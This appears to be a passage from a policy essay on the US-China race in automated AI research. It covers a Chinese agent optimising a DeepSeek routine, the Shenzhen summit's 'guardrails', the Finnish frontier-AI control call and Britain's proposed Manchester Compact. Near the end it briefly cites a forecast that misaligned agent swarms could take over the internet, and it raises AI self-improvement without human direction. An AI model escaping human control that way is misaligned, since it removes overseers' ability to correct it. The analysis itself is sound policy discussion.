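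The Chinese company ModelBest also has a self-improvement project. In early November, according to TMTPost's *中国人造出了那台"造AI的光刻机"吗？*, an AI agent called ForgeKernel, working without human help or access to the original code, wrote a version of one of DeepSeek's core routines that ran 9.8% faster than DeepSeek's own. The overall gain would be modest. If the routine took up half of a model's running time, the whole model would run about 5% faster.

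The episode also shows why a limit would be hard to draw. DeepSeek publishes the routine for anyone to use. A faster version would save money for a company that only wanted to run a chatbot, but it would also speed up research on the next model.

Zhipu and Tencent openly discuss their plans for automated AI research, which suggests that they don't expect the Chinese government to object. If the government believed that this research endangered human survival, it could stop its companies more easily than the American government could stop American ones, and it might not want to wait for a treaty. But stopping alone would widen the American lead. The government's inaction could therefore mean either that it isn't very worried or that it is strongly reluctant to fall further behind.

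jacquesthibs offers a different explanation. His impression is that Chinese companies increasingly take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. If that is true, they expect automated research to bring useful products, and neither a decisive advantage nor a catastrophe. Both of the rival predictions would then misjudge them, because both assume that the people in the race see how high the stakes are.

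### The November summit in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. They also discussed superintelligence without defining it. Other topics included about $60 billion of tariff reductions and Chinese purchases of American farm goods.

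On the same day, Trump told the leaders of other Asian and Pacific countries that the United States opposed global AI rules. Bloomberg quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", though he said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two presidents' positions.

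The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed "we're going to do some joint guardrails", and said that superintelligence "may be too super". RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) described this as an agreement to work out joint safety measures, so the measures did not exist yet. China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little.

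Trump's statements are less contradictory than they look, because a president can oppose a global regulator and still want a deal with one rival. In a bilateral deal, the United States could negotiate directly over what it gave up, without a vote by countries that have no leading AI companies. Many arms limits between the superpowers began bilaterally. But he may also have been telling each audience what it wanted to hear.

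The only specific point that either side has described concerns military use of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but a country could fully automate its AI research and still comply with it.

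The American government also tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the summit. The move deserves more weight than anything the presidents said about guardrails, because it costs American companies sales and could have spoiled the talks. It suggests that the United States values its lead enough to accept lost sales and put negotiations at risk, even when it wants something from China.

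A supporter of export controls could answer that they also make a limit easier to achieve. Anthropic argues that a longer lead gives the United States leverage in talks on safety, and with the controls in place, inspectors would have fewer chips to find in China. But China will see the controls as an attempt to keep it behind. Its negotiators would probably want the controls relaxed in return for accepting a research limit, while Amodei and others want the United States to keep them throughout.

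### Countries without a leading developer

Many other governments have gone further than the United States and China, at least on paper. On 21 September the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 22 signatories, two of them Finnish, from 20 countries and the European Commission. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaders of other countries could still join.

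The signatories want companies to run mandatory tests before releasing a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask United Nations members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

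The text does not limit automated AI research. If a model crossed a threshold, the states would meet, but its developer could continue. Tests before release would also miss systems that a company uses only for its own research, the systems that matter most for recursive self-improvement. This gap is surprising because the signatories cite warnings that AI could develop faster than people can manage the risks.

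Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the proposed institution but asked governments to press companies for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. He also asked governments to invest in devices that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. The second request could be more useful, because countries outside the race can develop these devices without waiting for either rival to agree.

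Stanciuc reports that Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain had signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. This fits the first-mover argument fairly well, because most of the signatories have little chance of building the best AI first and would lose little from a limit. It also fits the argument from fear, because they would still share in a catastrophe. India and Japan fit the first-mover argument less well, since neither leads in AI. They may have stayed away because of their relations with Washington or for reasons unconnected to AI.

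Signatories also had reason to ask for less than a ban, because they want AI's economic benefits. They insist in their statement that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries that have access to AI and those that don't. Slower research would also hurt a country that buys its AI abroad, though it would lose better products rather than a chance of supremacy.

Britain has made the most ambitious proposal to bring in the absent countries. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

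The G20 is a sensible place to try because all six absent powers, including Britain, belong to it. But it works by consensus, so the United States or China could remove anything it disliked. A promise of human oversight would probably survive, since Trump and Xi have both accepted something similar for military decisions. A rule on how much research AI may do without people would be harder to keep in the text.

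Timing is also a problem. In September Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet. If he is roughly right, a compact signed late in 2027 would come after the danger it was meant to prevent.

### Testing the two predictions

If the first-mover argument is right, the leader will resist a limit and its followers will ask for one. If the argument from fear is right, worried rivals will all move towards a deal and will mainly need reassurance. The table compares what the main actors asked for with the actions that affected their position in the race.

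| Actor | What it asked for | What it gave up | How it protected its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| American government | An incident hotline, joint guardrails with China, no global rules | Nothing reported | Tighter limits on chip exports |
| Chinese government | Human control of AI, cooperation on safety, fewer export controls | Nothing reported | A five-year plan that gives priority to AI |
| Anthropic | Laws to pace all leading companies | Some secrecy, and two weeks' use of new models in research | Dropped promises to pause alone |
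| OpenAI | Shared limits based on model capability | An early share sale and some speed | Private fundraising and more independent products |

The United States, which leads in AI, has resisted limits, as the first-mover argument implies. But China, the follower, has not clearly asked for a limit on automated research either. Xi asks for human control and cooperation, while China's companies pursue self-improvement with no sign that he disapproves. China's conduct fits the follower in the model by Roussel and colleagues, but the Trump administration plainly doesn't behave like the model's leader, who prefers to pause.

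Anthropic and OpenAI, both among the leaders, asked for common limits. OpenAI later suggested perplexity as a measure for them, at the end of November. Fear may explain these requests, and many employees at both companies seem sincerely afraid. Self-interest may also explain them, since a pause or speed limit that applied to everyone would keep the leaders in front. Amodei even says that one advantage of pacing is that American companies need not sacrifice their lead.

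An American law could bind all the American companies at once, with courts and inspectors to enforce it, so Anthropic can ask for a limit without trusting OpenAI. No authority can bind the United States and China in this way. Trump and Xi would have to trust each other or build the inspection system themselves.

Fear seems to have affected what both governments say. In September Trump called the danger a hoax, and two months later he said superintelligence might be "too super". *Qiushi* published its warning that same week. Warnings from company heads and the American public's wish for slower progress are more likely causes of Trump's change of tone than a shrinking American lead, because there is little evidence that the lead shrank that autumn. However, a politician who responds to voters may change his words without changing his estimate of the danger, and two months of remarks by one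 president are limited evidence.

The steps the two countries have taken could fit either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. States that mainly lacked trust, as in a stag hunt, would sensibly start with a dialogue and a hotline, then agree on definitions, and only later allow inspections. But states in a prisoner's dilemma could take the same first steps to reduce the risk of war while they raced. The next stage would better distinguish the two, because rivals who wanted a limit would begin to exchange information about how far AI has automated their research, even though this would reveal how close each was to success.

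A third explanation is that neither government yet believes in the most extreme outcomes. Trump doubted the danger, and many people in Chinese companies may doubt that superintelligence is possible. Governments with these doubts would refuse to give up ordinary commercial and military benefits for a treaty against a catastrophe they didn't expect. Moving first would still matter to them, but only as a way to get better products and weapons a little sooner. Evidence that convinced both governments of the danger could then change their positions a great deal.

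There is also no public sign that either government has received a precise offer to limit automated research on both sides, with inspections. Trump refused to share technology with China or accept global regulation, but neither proposal was a mutual limit of this kind. His refusal in September is therefore weaker evidence about such a limit than it first seems, as is Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb.
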